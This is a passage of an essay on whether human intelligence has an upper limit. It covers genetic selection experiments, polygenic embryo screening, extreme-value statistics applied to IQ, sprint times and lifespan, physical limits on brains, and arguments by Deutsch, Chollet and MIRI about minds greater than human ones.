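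The number and size of the genetic effects also match Fisher's model. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 locations in the genome contributed to the gap in oil content, and that none accounted for more than 2% of it.

But Hsu's argument requires all the variation to have been there at the start, and the experiment doesn't prove that it was. Dudley thinks that many helpful variants were present but uncommon in the original maize, and that this could explain the long response. He also discusses proposals that new mutations contributed and that old variants gained new effects as the genes around them changed. The environment mattered too. In a parallel experiment on protein, the gain per generation nearly doubled after the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53.

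The maize strains also reached some limits. The low-oil strain stopped changing after generation 76, when it had almost no oil left to lose. After 116 generations, the high-protein strain no longer seems to be responding to selection, though its plants still vary. As the high-oil strain gained oil between generations 65 and 100, its starch content fell from 43.5% to 33.6%.

Such gains can harm the animals. Hsu notes that wild chickens lay roughly one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. A hen takes some of the calcium for each shell from her own skeleton, and weak bones and fractures are common in hens bred to lay this often. They also can't lay much faster, because an egg takes about a day to form, so a breeder who extrapolated from the earlier gains to several eggs a day would have been wrong.

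### Would the effects keep adding up?

The additive model can't be true over the whole range of possible genomes. Hsu estimates that about as many variants affect height as affect intelligence, so we can do the same calculation for height. The SD of men's height is about 7 cm. If 10,000 harmful variants each have a frequency of 10%, a man with none would be 33 SD above average, or about 4 metres tall. A man with all 10,000 would be 300 SD below average and have a height of minus 19 metres.

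Researchers have tested the model only over a much smaller range. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found that a genetic score predicted cognitive outcomes about equally well from 3 SD below the mean to 3 SD above it. People at the top of that range had an advantage of only about 1 to 2 SD in their actual cognitive and educational outcomes. A linear relationship over that range is very weak evidence about what would happen at 17 or 33 SD.

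Extrapolation has failed in maize as well. Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, extended the trend lines from the Illinois experiment and found that at least 9 of 12 predictions were seriously wrong. He could predict the high-oil strain very accurately by analysing the parts of the kernel that determine its oil content. Nobody knows enough about how genes build an intelligent brain to do the same for IQ.

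In *Epistasis vs additivity* (2011), a post on his blog, Hsu argues that differences between people can be mostly additive even when genes interact strongly. Suppose that two variants each lower IQ by 1 point alone, but by 4 points together, and that 1% of people carry each one. Only one person in 10,000 carries both, so adding up two separate effects explains 98% of the variance that the pair causes. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* makes the same general point, that additive variance can dominate even when genes interact, because most variants are either rare or very common.

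This explains well why the additive model works for people alive today, but it doesn't show that the model would work for someone with a very different genome. If harmful variants make each other's effects worse, as in the example, then removing the first few hundred would help much more than removing the last few hundred.

Hansen (2013) reports a consensus that interactions between genes have only small and temporary effects on the response to selection, but argues that they matter when they consistently push in one direction. *Estimating directional epistasis* found such a pattern in chickens selected for body weight, where genetic effects became larger as the birds became heavier. Estimates of the increase per 100 grams ranged from less than 1% to more than sixfold, depending on the method. So interactions could also carry selection further than the additive model predicts, but the size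 of the effect is very uncertain.

Even a model with no interactions eventually becomes inaccurate under selection, because the helpful variants become common and the variation shrinks. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* gives a rule of thumb that one standard version, with *N* variants, should hold for about √*N* generations, which is about 30 generations for 1,000 variants and 100 for 10,000.

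Hsu's best reply is that he doesn't need the model to hold up to the maximum. Even if it failed at 10 SD, people could still be far more intelligent than von Neumann. The maize makes this more plausible, since breeders moved it tens of SDs, which nobody could have predicted. But they moved it in small steps, and at every step they could only use plants that had grown and produced seed. A genome designed from a list of variants would not have been tested in this way. The physical limits of brains might also cap intelligence, however many helpful variants exist.

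Another objection is that most variants affect more than one trait, so selection for intelligence would change other traits too. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* compared siblings and found that cognitive ability at 16 was about 0.1 SD higher for each SD increase in the genetic score for autism. Genetic scores for other psychiatric conditions showed no reliable link to cognitive ability within families.

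Weak links like this give little reason to worry about a gain of a few IQ points, but they become important for gains as large as Hsu has in mind. If intelligence has a genetic correlation of 0.1 with another trait, raising intelligence by 1 SD changes the other trait by 0.1 SD, and raising it by 30 SD changes the other trait by 3 SD. Breeders can reduce such side effects by selecting on several traits at once, but this slows progress on each trait and requires knowing about the side effects in advance.

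Another problem is that IQ measures rank, not an amount of intelligence. Maize that is 22.4% oil contains a definite amount of oil, however many SDs that is from the original average, whereas an IQ of 350 or 600 only describes a rank that no population could contain. Hsu could avoid IQ by saying that a person might have no harmful variants, which is a clear statement about her DNA. But nobody has a scale on which the variants' effects stay the same size, and he would need one to say how much more intelligent she would be.

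### Predicting intelligence from DNA

In 2014 Hsu also forecast that within ten years researchers would be able to predict cognitive ability from DNA. He estimated that they would need data on about a million people, or 100 for every genetic variant that affects it.

Researchers now do this with *polygenic scores*. They estimate each variant's effect from large samples, then add up the effects of the variants a person carries. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* puts the figure at up to 18% when educational outcomes are included.

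Hsu was right that adding up many tiny effects would work and that it would take enormous samples. But a score that explains 11% of the variance does not predict IQ accurately. If we guess that everyone has an IQ of 100, our errors have an SD of 15 points, and using the score reduces that to 14.2. A score that captured every genetic influence would reduce it to 10.6 if genes accounted for half the variance, so researchers have achieved less than a fifth of the possible reduction.

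Some of the 11% may not be a direct effect of people's genes. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that people who are genetically alike also tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances, which polygenic scores then reflect. Parents with a high score may also provide a better education. Comparing siblings removes most of these effects, because siblings grow up in the same family and differ by chance in which genes they inherit. Lin and colleagues found that the scores predicted differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people.

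Parents who want to choose among embryos need predictions that are accurate between siblings. Several American companies now offer embryo screening. Hsu co-founded one of them, Genomic Prediction, so he has had a commercial interest in the technology. Another, Herasight, screens for traits that include IQ, as Stein reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026).

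Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports the largest claim, which Nucleus Genomics made in September 2026 when it announced a model that explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. Nucleus tested the model on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The 19% is an estimate for underlying ability, corrected for the unreliability of the Biobank's short reasoning test. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, a typical estimate, the model explains about 11% of the variance in the siblings' actual scores.

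Nucleus says that among ten embryos, the highest and lowest predicted IQs will differ by 14.3 points on average. This follows from its claim that its model explains 19% of the variance in IQ. Predicted IQs would then have an SD of about 6.5 points among unrelated people and about 4.6 among embryos of the same parents, which vary less. Ten random draws from a normal curve span 3.08 SD on average, and 3.08 × 4.6 is about 14 points.

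But parents who didn't use the model would typically get an average embryo, not the worst one. Compared with an average embryo, the best of ten would score about 7 points higher and the best of five about 5. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated gains of about 3 and 2.5 points, respectively. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) points out that many couples get only two or three viable embryos from a cycle of IVF. On Nucleus's figures, the gain would be about 2.6 points with two embryos and 3.9 with three.

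These are averages, and individual children would vary widely around them. If Nucleus's figures are right and siblings' IQs correlate at 0.4, parents who chose the top embryo of ten would still face about a 30% chance that a random one of the other nine would have grown into a more intelligent child.

A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic embryo screening in the clinic, because it was unproven. No child whose parents used the new model is old enough to take an IQ test.

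Even with a perfect genetic score, parents choosing among their embryos would not get close to the combinations Hsu describes. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, the best of ten embryos would be only about 12 points above the average one, because the parents' variants limit what their embryos can inherit. To go much further, people would have to repeat the selection over many generations, as the maize breeders did, or edit thousands of variants whose effects nobody has yet measured accurately.

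## Would a natural ceiling show in the curve?

The argument from the rarity of very able people to a limit on intelligence goes like this:

1. Very high intelligence is extremely rare, and nobody stands far above everyone else.
2. If much higher intelligence were possible, someone among the billions of people who have lived would have had it.
3. The most intelligent people must therefore be close to a limit.

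Other arguments for a limit don't depend on rarity. Kelly (2017), a technology writer who doubts that superhuman AI is coming, claims that no known physical quantity is infinite and asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He may be right that intelligence is finite, but the limit could be just above the best human minds or far beyond them. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues that human intelligence levels off because natural selection can't act on further improvements. That might explain why people stopped becoming more intelligent, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't be more intelligent than they are.

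A basic problem with the argument from rarity is that norming by rank makes high IQs rare by definition. If everyone became much better at reasoning and test makers normed a new test, an IQ of 145 would be just as rare as before.

### The highest score to expect

Even if we accept the scale and the normal curve, we should expect the highest IQ in the world to be only about 195. Suppose we pick *N* people at random from a normal curve, and let F(*b*) be the share of people who score below *b*. The expected number of people above *b* is *N* × (1 − F(*b*)). The highest score will usually be close to the point where this number is one, so

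F(b) = 1 − 1/N

Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2019) use the same condition in *Penultimate analysis of the conditional multivariate extremes tail model*. They also approximate *b*, in SDs, as √(2 ln *N*). This approximation is too high for real populations (6.75 instead of 6.33 for 8 billion people), but it shows how slowly the record rises as the population grows.

| Number of people | Typical highest score | IQ |
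|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.09 SD | 146 |
| 1 million | 4.75 SD | 171 |
| 1 billion | 6.00 SD | 190 |
| 8 billion (roughly everyone alive) | 6.33 SD | 195 |
| 117 billion (roughly everyone ever born) | 6.73 SD | 201 |
| 1 trillion | 7.03 SD | 206 |

About 15 times as many people have been born as are alive today, but including all of them raises the expected record IQ by only 6 points. Someone using the argument from rarity could put the limit near 146 if they knew only a town of 1,000 people, or near 171 if they knew a million. Both estimates would be wrong because they depend on how many people are counted. A typical record of 250 would take about 130 sextillion people, a trillion times as many as have ever lived.

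The normal curve also predicts that nobody will score far above everyone else. Among 8 billion people, the expected gap between the highest score and the second highest is only about 2.3 points, and the thousandth highest score is about 177.

For the same reason, we can't learn much from the fact that nobody has clearly surpassed Isaac Newton. The world had about 600 million people in 1700, so the expected record was about 6 points lower than today's. Luck alone can move the record that much, since in a population of 8 billion the record has a 90% chance of falling between 192 and 202.

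We can also calculate how much the absence of higher scores should change our minds. Suppose we knew that none of the 117 billion people ever born had an IQ above 210. This would be certain if there is a limit at 210, but it would also have a 98.7% chance of happening if there is no limit and the normal curve is right. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of the limit at 50.3%.

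In practice the evidence is even weaker, because many of those 117 billion people died in childhood, most never went to school, and almost none took an intelligence test. The person with the most capable brain in history could have lived and died without anyone finding out.

The argument would have more force if the upper tail were fat. On the symmetrical heavy-tailed curve that Burt fitted to his schoolchildren, more than a thousand people alive today would have IQs above 250, and the record would be about 400. If that curve described people well up to 170 or 180, and a thorough search then found nobody above 200, we would have a good reason to think that something stops people from going higher. But nobody has made such a search, and no test could measure scores that high. The difference between a record of 195 and one of 400 also shows how little we can learn about the highest IQ in the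 world from a few thousand ordinary scores.

### A distant limit leaves no trace

A distribution can have a hard maximum and still look normal in any sample we could collect. In the earlier example of 10,000 coin tosses, the maximum corresponds to an IQ of 1,600, but the number of people above 195 is only about 1% smaller than on a normal curve with no maximum. Even if we tested everyone alive, we couldn't tell the two distributions apart.

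A much closer limit would also be hard to see. With 100 coins, the maximum is 10 SD above the mean, or an IQ of 250. Among 8 billion people, we should expect four or five to get at least 80 heads, or an IQ of about 190, while the normal curve predicts about 15. To notice the shortfall, we would have to give a perfectly accurate test to nearly everyone in the world.

Lopsided causes make a bigger difference, but it is still small. In the calculation based on Hsu's paper that put the maximum 33 SD above the mean, the highest IQ expected among 8 billion people would be about 192 instead of 195.

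AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* gives a biological reason why the curve need not reveal a limit. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from mutation-selection balance, two species with the same mutation rate and selection pressure could have similar curves even if one had much more room for improvement.

### What a nearby limit would look like

A limit would be visible in the curve if many people were close to it. If intelligence depended only on rare harmful variants with equal effects, and the average person carried nine of them, the number carried would have an SD of about 3. IQ has an SD of 15, so each variant would lower IQ by 5 points, and a person with none would have the maximum IQ of 145. About 1 person in 8,100 would have none, so nearly a million people alive today would have that maximum IQ.

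The distribution would have a long lower tail and a compressed upper half, with a skew of −0.33. A test with a standard error of 3 points would blur the edge at 145, but almost nobody would score above 160, where the normal curve predicts about 250,000 people.

The Scottish surveys showed a compressed upper half, but the test's shortage of hard questions probably caused much of it. A limit on minds and a limit on a test look the same in the scores. The American Stanford–Binet scores showed no such compression, which is some evidence against a limit around 145 but no evidence either way about a limit at 250.

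### How statisticians estimate a limit

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Researchers choose a high threshold, ignore everything below it and study how quickly values above it become rarer. For a very wide range of distributions, the values above a sufficiently high threshold follow approximately the same formula, the *generalised Pareto distribution*. The chance that a value above the threshold exceeds it by more than *t* is

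P(excess > t) = (1 + ξt ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how far values typically extend beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ determines whether there is a limit. *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (2026) describes three cases. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no end. If it is zero, the formula becomes the exponential curve e^(−t/σ), which also has no end. If it is negative, no value can exceed the threshold by more than σ ÷ |ξ|.

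With a scale of 5 and a shape of −0.2, for example, the limit is 25 units above the threshold. The chance of exceeding the threshold by 20 units is then about 1 in 3,100, compared with about 1 in 55 for the same scale and a shape of zero.

Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used this approach to estimate how fast a person can run 100 metres. They collected 25,244 race times from 5,618 men between 1991 and 2023, using up to five annual bests for each runner. From the fastest 5% they estimated a shape of about −0.20. They put the ultimate men's record at 9.56 seconds, 0.02 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, with a 95% lower bound of 9.49. For women they estimated 10.34 seconds, compared with a record of 10.49.

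Earlier studies had left more room for improvement in the men's record. One of them, published in 2008, used a single personal best from each of 970 men, whereas Einmahl and He had far more data and allowed for differences between runners. They treat 9.56 seconds as a middle estimate that someone could well beat. This estimate also applies only to present conditions, so people might run faster with different training or equipment.

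Weightlifters' results also point to a limit. In *How much can a human being lift?*, Leonelli (2026) analysed 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes and found a probability above 0.999 that men's strength has an upper limit. For men weighing 110 kg, the estimated limit was 1% to 3% above the heaviest lifts since 2019. For women weighing 86 kg, it was 12% above the heaviest snatch and 16% above the heaviest clean and jerk.

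These limits also depend on conditions. Leonelli started the analysis in 2017, partly because retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics had exposed 61 doping violations in weightlifting. The heaviest lifts by women weighing 86 kg date from 2009 and 2012, and nobody has come close to them since.

### When an unlimited curve looks limited

A normal curve has no limit but can still produce a negative shape, so a negative shape doesn't prove that a limit exists. The shape for a normal curve approaches zero only as the threshold rises towards infinity. Lugrin and colleagues approximate it as −1 ÷ (2 ln *N*) for the highest of *N* values, which is still about −0.02 for 8 billion people. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) explains that a shape fitted to a finite sample tends to be closer to this intermediate value than to the value approached at infinity.

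The error can be large. Fitting the generalised Pareto formula to the top 5% of a perfect normal curve, by matching the average and variance of the scores, gives a shape of −0.13 and an apparent limit at an IQ of about 178. The curve has no limit, and about 700 of 8 billion people would score above that. The sprint estimates are further below zero than −0.13, so this error alone probably doesn't explain them, but a slightly negative shape is weak evidence of a limit.

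The same problem is central to a dispute about how long people can live. Studies of Belgian and Dutch deaths found negative shapes and estimated finite maximum lifespans. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, objected that deaths around age 100 had too much influence on these estimates. The risk of dying rises steeply at that age, and the formula extends that rise until death becomes certain. Data on older people suggest that the risk levels off by about 109.

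Belzile and colleagues combined data from several countries and estimated the limit again with different thresholds.

| Ages included | Estimated maximum lifespan | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 105 | about 135 years | 131 to 143 |
| Above 108 | about 147 years | 133 to more than 180 |
| Above 110 | more than 180 years, if there is a limit | 131 to no apparent upper bound |

The estimated limit on human lifespan rises as the data approach it. Above age 109, deaths fit an exponential curve, with about half of people surviving each further year. A 110-year-old would therefore have roughly a one in a million chance of reaching 130, about the same as a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row. Nobody is likely to reach 130 soon, although the model has no limit. *Human life is unlimited* (2017) came to a similar conclusion using data on people who had lived past 110.

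Belzile and colleagues also reject attempts to find a limit on lifespan from trends in the age of the oldest person to die each year. Such trends provide little evidence about the limit, especially when researchers ignore how many people were old enough to break the record. Looking for a ceiling on intelligence in a list of famous geniuses has the same problem, and their scores can't be verified the way ages can be checked against birth certificates.

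Their review is convincing about the data below 105, but it doesn't establish that lifespans are unlimited. The number of people roughly halves with each additional year of age, so very few reach the ages that matter most. The evidence is compatible with no limit, or with one well above 122, the age at which Jeanne Calment died.

### Why the method doesn't work on IQ

Researchers could put IQs into the same formula, but the result would depend on how the test maker had built the scale. If she had matched the scores to a normal curve, the formula would recover the tail of that curve and give the false limit near 178.

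Changing the units can also create or remove a limit. Suppose that scores above some threshold follow an exponential curve and exceed it by 5 points on average, with no upper limit. Now replace each excess *t* with a new value *y*:

y = 25 × (1 − e^(−t/25))

The new scale hardly changes small distances above the threshold, so 1 point becomes 0.98, but it shrinks larger ones, so 25 points become 15.8 and 100 become 24.5. Nobody can be more than 25 points above the threshold on this scale, and the scores follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape of exactly −0.2. The people, their order and their answers are the same. Whether the scores have a limit therefore depends on the scale, and we can't tell from test answers which scale has equal units.

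Sprinting and weightlifting don't have this problem, because seconds and kilograms mean the same thing at every level of performance. Leonelli uses a version of the Rasch model in which the lifter's strength is the ability, the weight on the bar sets the difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the ratio of the two. IQ questions have no physical measure of difficulty, so test makers have to infer it from how many people answer correctly.

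Test ceilings make a natural limit even harder to detect. A stopwatch can record any time a runner achieves, but the ordinary WISC-V tables don't go above 160 for the Full Scale IQ. A researcher who fitted the formula to scores from such a test might easily mistake the test's limit for a limit on children's intelligence. Extended norms don't help, because the test makers set their highest scores by extending the normal curve.

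There are also too few cases of very high scores. The top 5% of the WISC-V norming sample is only about 110 children. Searches for gifted children find more, but nobody knows what share of the very able they miss. Researchers who study lifespan have to exclude people whose ages can't be verified, and they need to know exactly which deaths their records cover. The collections of very high IQs don't come close to meeting that standard.

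Weightlifting shows another difficulty, because lifters choose how much to attempt and the official result is only the heaviest weight they lifted successfully. Fitting the distribution to these best lifts alone would have put the men's limits 6 and 12 kg higher. Leonelli also could learn little from competition results about how far below their true maximum athletes set their attempts, and had to use outside evidence about how much strength varies between attempts. Estimates of intelligence from people's achievements would be even less reliable, because nobody knows how close a scientist came to the hardest problem she could have solved.

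### Height

Height is a better test of the argument from rarity because it has real units and most adults' heights roughly follow a normal curve. If men average 178 cm with an SD of 7 cm, the tallest of 4 billion men should be about 222 cm. Someone who knew only the curve and reasoned about height the way people reason about intelligence might conclude that human bodies can't grow much taller.

Robert Wadlow, an American born in 1918, was 272 cm tall, half a metre taller than the record the normal curve predicts. His height was more than 13 SD above the mean, which the curve predicts for fewer than one man in 10^40. He grew so tall because his pituitary gland produced far too much growth hormone, not because of an extremely unlikely combination of thousands of small causes. He was still growing when he died at 22.

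So the normal curve predicts no men much taller than 222 cm for reasons unrelated to the greatest height a body can reach. Small differences in genes and nutrition rarely add up to a greater height than that, but a single change to the process that controls growth can make someone much taller. Like children with severe intellectual disabilities, Wadlow belongs to a separate group with its own cause, though he was at the upper end of the distribution.

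His case doesn't show that anyone could have an IQ of 300. One hormone can add half a metre to a person's height, but nobody has found a single cause that adds even 60 points to an IQ. Growing taller may also be a much simpler change than becoming more intelligent, since the body mostly has to keep doing what it already does.

Wadlow's body grew to 272 cm but couldn't support him properly at that size. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. One of the braces caused a blister, which became infected and killed him. A limit on human intelligence might be similar, with brains able to become more capable only by putting increasing strain on the rest of the body.

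## What limits human brains, and whether the limits bind other minds

Human brains get their energy from food, send signals slowly and have to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth. Researchers have measured some of these constraints accurately, but how much they limit intelligence is mostly conjecture. A mind not made of neurons might avoid all of these constraints.

### Energy and heat

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's resting energy, roughly 15 to 20 watts, or 300 to 400 kilocalories a day. At around age five, the brain's share of resting energy is close to two-thirds. Hunger probably limited our ancestors' brains. Zahid Padamsey and colleagues reported in 2022 that the visual cortex of underfed mice saved energy by encoding images less precisely. But someone today who needed another 400 kilocalories a day for a more powerful brain could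 get them from a large sandwich. The energy demand may explain why we didn't evolve such brains, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

Most of this energy doesn't seem to go to computation. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy to send signals between neurons as to compute.

The energy a brain uses ends up as heat. With no blood to carry the heat away, 20 watts would warm a brain by 1 °C about every four minutes. At a normal rate of flow, blood can remove that heat by leaving the brain only about 0.4 °C warmer than it arrived. Nina Rzechorzek and colleagues found in 2022 that healthy brains are hotter than doctors had thought, averaging 38.5 °C, with some deep regions above 40 °C. Brains may therefore tolerate more heat than expected, or be closer to overheating. Nobody has shown that overheating limits human intelligence.

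The laws of physics would allow a far more efficient brain. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about once a second. Even if every signal erased a thousand bits, the brain would be using tens of thousands of times the minimum energy.

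### Birth and signal speed

The width of the mother's pelvis doesn't fix how large an adult's brain can be, because a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. Surgeons can also deliver a baby with a large head by Caesarean section. Newer evidence has weakened the usual explanation for difficult human births, which is that a wider pelvis would make walking less efficient, so babies' heads can't get much bigger. In 2015, Anna Warrener and colleagues measured people walking and running and found that those with wider hips didn't use more energy. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues had proposed in 2012 that the mother's metabolism determines when a baby is born, because by late pregnancy she is using energy at about twice her normal resting rate. Researchers still disagree about these explanations.

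Larger brains might not raise intelligence much. Among living people, brain volume and intelligence scores correlate at only about 0.2 to 0.3. Someone with a brain about a tenth larger than average (1 SD) would score about 4 IQ points above average.

The distance signals must travel is a more serious limit. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, but many of the long fibres inside the brain are much slower. Dorien van Blooijs and colleagues (2023) measured signals through electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy. A signal from the front of the brain to the parietal lobe, further back, took about 45 milliseconds in a four-year-old and 20 in a 38-year-old. Speeds kept rising until at least age 30, later than scientists had thought.

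Doubling a brain's length, width and height would give it eight times the volume, but signals would have to travel twice as far. To arrive on time they would have to go twice as fast, which requires an insulated fibre about twice as thick. Each fibre, being twice as long and twice as thick, would take up eight times as much space, so the larger brain would have no room for any more long fibres than before. It would have to accept longer delays or do more of its work locally. Elephants do have brains about three times the size of ours, and nobody knows how much reasoning would suffer from longer delays.

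### Trade-offs between abilities

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that people aren't more intelligent because improving one ability tends to damage something else. They compared intelligence to height. Being eight feet tall might be useful, but most hearts couldn't pump blood that high (Association for Psychological Science, *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*).

One kind of trade-off occurs within a single ability. Concentration is useful, but someone who concentrates too long on one approach misses better ones. In Hills and Hertwig's example, a person finds ideas quickly at first and then more slowly, and needs five seconds to switch to a new approach. If she stays with each approach for *t* seconds, her rate of progress is

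rate = (1 − e^(−0.6t)) ÷ (t + 5)

Staying for about three seconds is best. Staying for ten lowers the rate by 36%, and leaving after one lowers it by 28%. A drug that improves concentration should therefore help a distractible person and harm someone who already switches at the right time. Hills and Hertwig cite small studies in which modafinil helped only people with lower IQs, and amphetamines helped low scorers on a word puzzle but made high scorers do worse. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues found something similar in 2023 when they gave 40 people stimulants before a hard packing problem. The participants put in more effort but used it less well.

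Other trade-offs are between different abilities. Solomon Shereshevskii, whom the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades, had an apparently limitless memory but struggled to recognise faces, because he noticed how every change of expression altered them. Hills and Hertwig argue that evolution should have balanced such abilities, so that any further gain in one would be outweighed by the loss in another.

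Such trade-offs are plausible, but single cases like Shereshevskii's are weak evidence for them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is the opposite of what a simple trade-off predicts. That doesn't rule out trade-offs. People with larger houses tend to have more expensive cars because some people have more money, even though money spent on a house can't also be spent on a car. Camille Williams and colleagues (2022) found no higher rate of psychiatric disorders among the most able people in the UK Biobank, which is evidence against the common claim that high intelligence brings a greater risk of mental illness.

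Even a perfect balance would have suited only the conditions in which our ancestors lived. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch doubts that those conditions favoured original thinking at all. He points out that for hundreds of thousands of years, technology changed too slowly for anyone to benefit from an invention within their lifetime. He concludes that human brains evolved to preserve and copy what people already knew. If he is right, natural selection never pushed the ability to make discoveries towards a limit.

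### Deutsch's argument from universality

Deutsch nevertheless thinks other minds couldn't be much more intelligent than ours in any deep sense. A computer that can perform a small set of basic operations can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine *universal*. If all thinking is computation, and the brain is universal, then people can think anything that another mind can. Other minds might be faster or remember more, but Deutsch argues that people could use the same technology to catch up.

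Some scientists suspect that certain ideas will always be beyond us, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch responded to this in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Patel. He argued that if understanding an idea required a special part of the brain, engineers could in principle build a device that sent the same signals to the neurons around it, and a person with the device could then understand the idea. This is a good argument that no idea is permanently out of reach if people can have any upgrade they need, but we can conclude much less from it about the brains people have now.

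Patel asked whether the fifth or more of American adults who, in a literacy survey, couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said they could learn the subject if they also learned the culture around it, and that the difference is one of software except in cases of brain damage. Patel objected that identical twins have similar IQs even when different families raise them. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some trait that researchers haven't thought to measure. That is possible, but he didn't name the trait, and one could explain away almost any result in a similar way.

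Deutsch also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could install one there. If so, universality doesn't explain why people study physics and apes don't. Nearly all of the difference would come from software, so he would need a separate argument that no software is much better than ours. His argument is that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing. But two minds could both have that ability and still differ enormously in how often they find a good explanation.

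### What universality leaves out

Universality describes what a machine can eventually compute, regardless of how long it takes. A person with pencil and paper could do anything a computer does in a billion steps, but at one step per second it would take her 32 years.

A computer's method matters as much as its speed. To find the shortest route through 30 cities, a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe to check them all. A method from 1962, which saves the best partial routes and reuses them, needs about a trillion steps, or 16 minutes on the same computer. Deutsch could reply that people can learn the better method, but someone had to find it first. A mind that found such methods more easily would be more intelligent in a way that extra speed doesn't capture.

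Memory causes a similar problem. *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which people don't have, so the amount of memory they do have limits which theories they can hold in mind. Quantum computers are an extreme case, because the standard description of 300 quantum bits needs 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A person could work through such a machine's calculations in principle, but not in practice.

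Universality also doesn't tell us how much evidence a mind needs. Imagine two programs predicting the flips of a coin. One follows a rule from the eighteenth century. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of another head at

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate will usually be within about 3 percentage points after 200 flips. No program could do much better without knowing something else about the coin. But if the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule ends up giving heads a one-third chance on every flip, while a person soon predicts every flip correctly. A program that finds the pattern could run on the same computer as the rule. Greater intelligence therefore helps far more with the repeating pattern than with the biased coin.

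### Chollet's argument from circumstances

The AI researcher François Chollet gave a different argument against vastly superior minds in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain can't be intelligent on its own. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and would have met few problems that stretched her. In his view, most of our ability to solve problems comes from books, tools and institutions built up over thousands of years. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish a person's own cognitive capacity from the wider ability to solve problems with technology.

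Chollet supported this by arguing that if the brain mattered most, people with IQs far outside the normal range would live equally unusual lives and solve problems that everyone else thought impossible, but most of them don't. The long-term studies of gifted children partly support him. Many of the children became successful professors, lawyers and executives, but none came to dominate the world.

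*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Its main objection is that Chollet's argument would also prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and even the cleverest have never built a rocket. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and the animals didn't learn to read books or do arithmetic as children do, so the brain matters as well as circumstances.

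MIRI also gives a genetic reason why geniuses tell us little about what other minds could do. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population has each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection could rarely favour such an uncommon combination, so complex abilities have to develop from parts that nearly everyone already has. Einstein's brain was therefore a slightly different version of the ordinary human design. We would expect people like him to be only moderately more powerful than others, whether or not a different design could do far better.

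Chollet also argued that general intelligence doesn't exist because of the *no free lunch* theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. But most of those problems have no pattern. In a world where every sequence of coin flips was equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would give no reason to expect another. Our world has patterns that a good learner can use, so the theorem doesn't prevent one mind from being better than another at nearly everything that comes up in it.

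His strongest point is that bottlenecks limit what faster thinking can achieve. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however fast the researchers think. MIRI accepts a version of this, guessing that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster. Greater intelligence might therefore add much less power than people expect, but a 50-fold speedup would still be enormous.

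In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) looked for a definition of intelligence that would allow comparisons between machines and people. According to *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he defined it as how efficiently something acquires new skills. This efficiency has a maximum, since no learner can get more from its experience than the experience contains. In a later post, quoted in the blog *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he compared improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, because the improvements eventually become marginal. For example, once someone has learned to always guess heads for a coin with a 73% chance of heads, more intelligence won't improve their guesses. But this doesn't show that people are close to the maximum on hard problems such as discovering a law of physics, and nobody has measured that.

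### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

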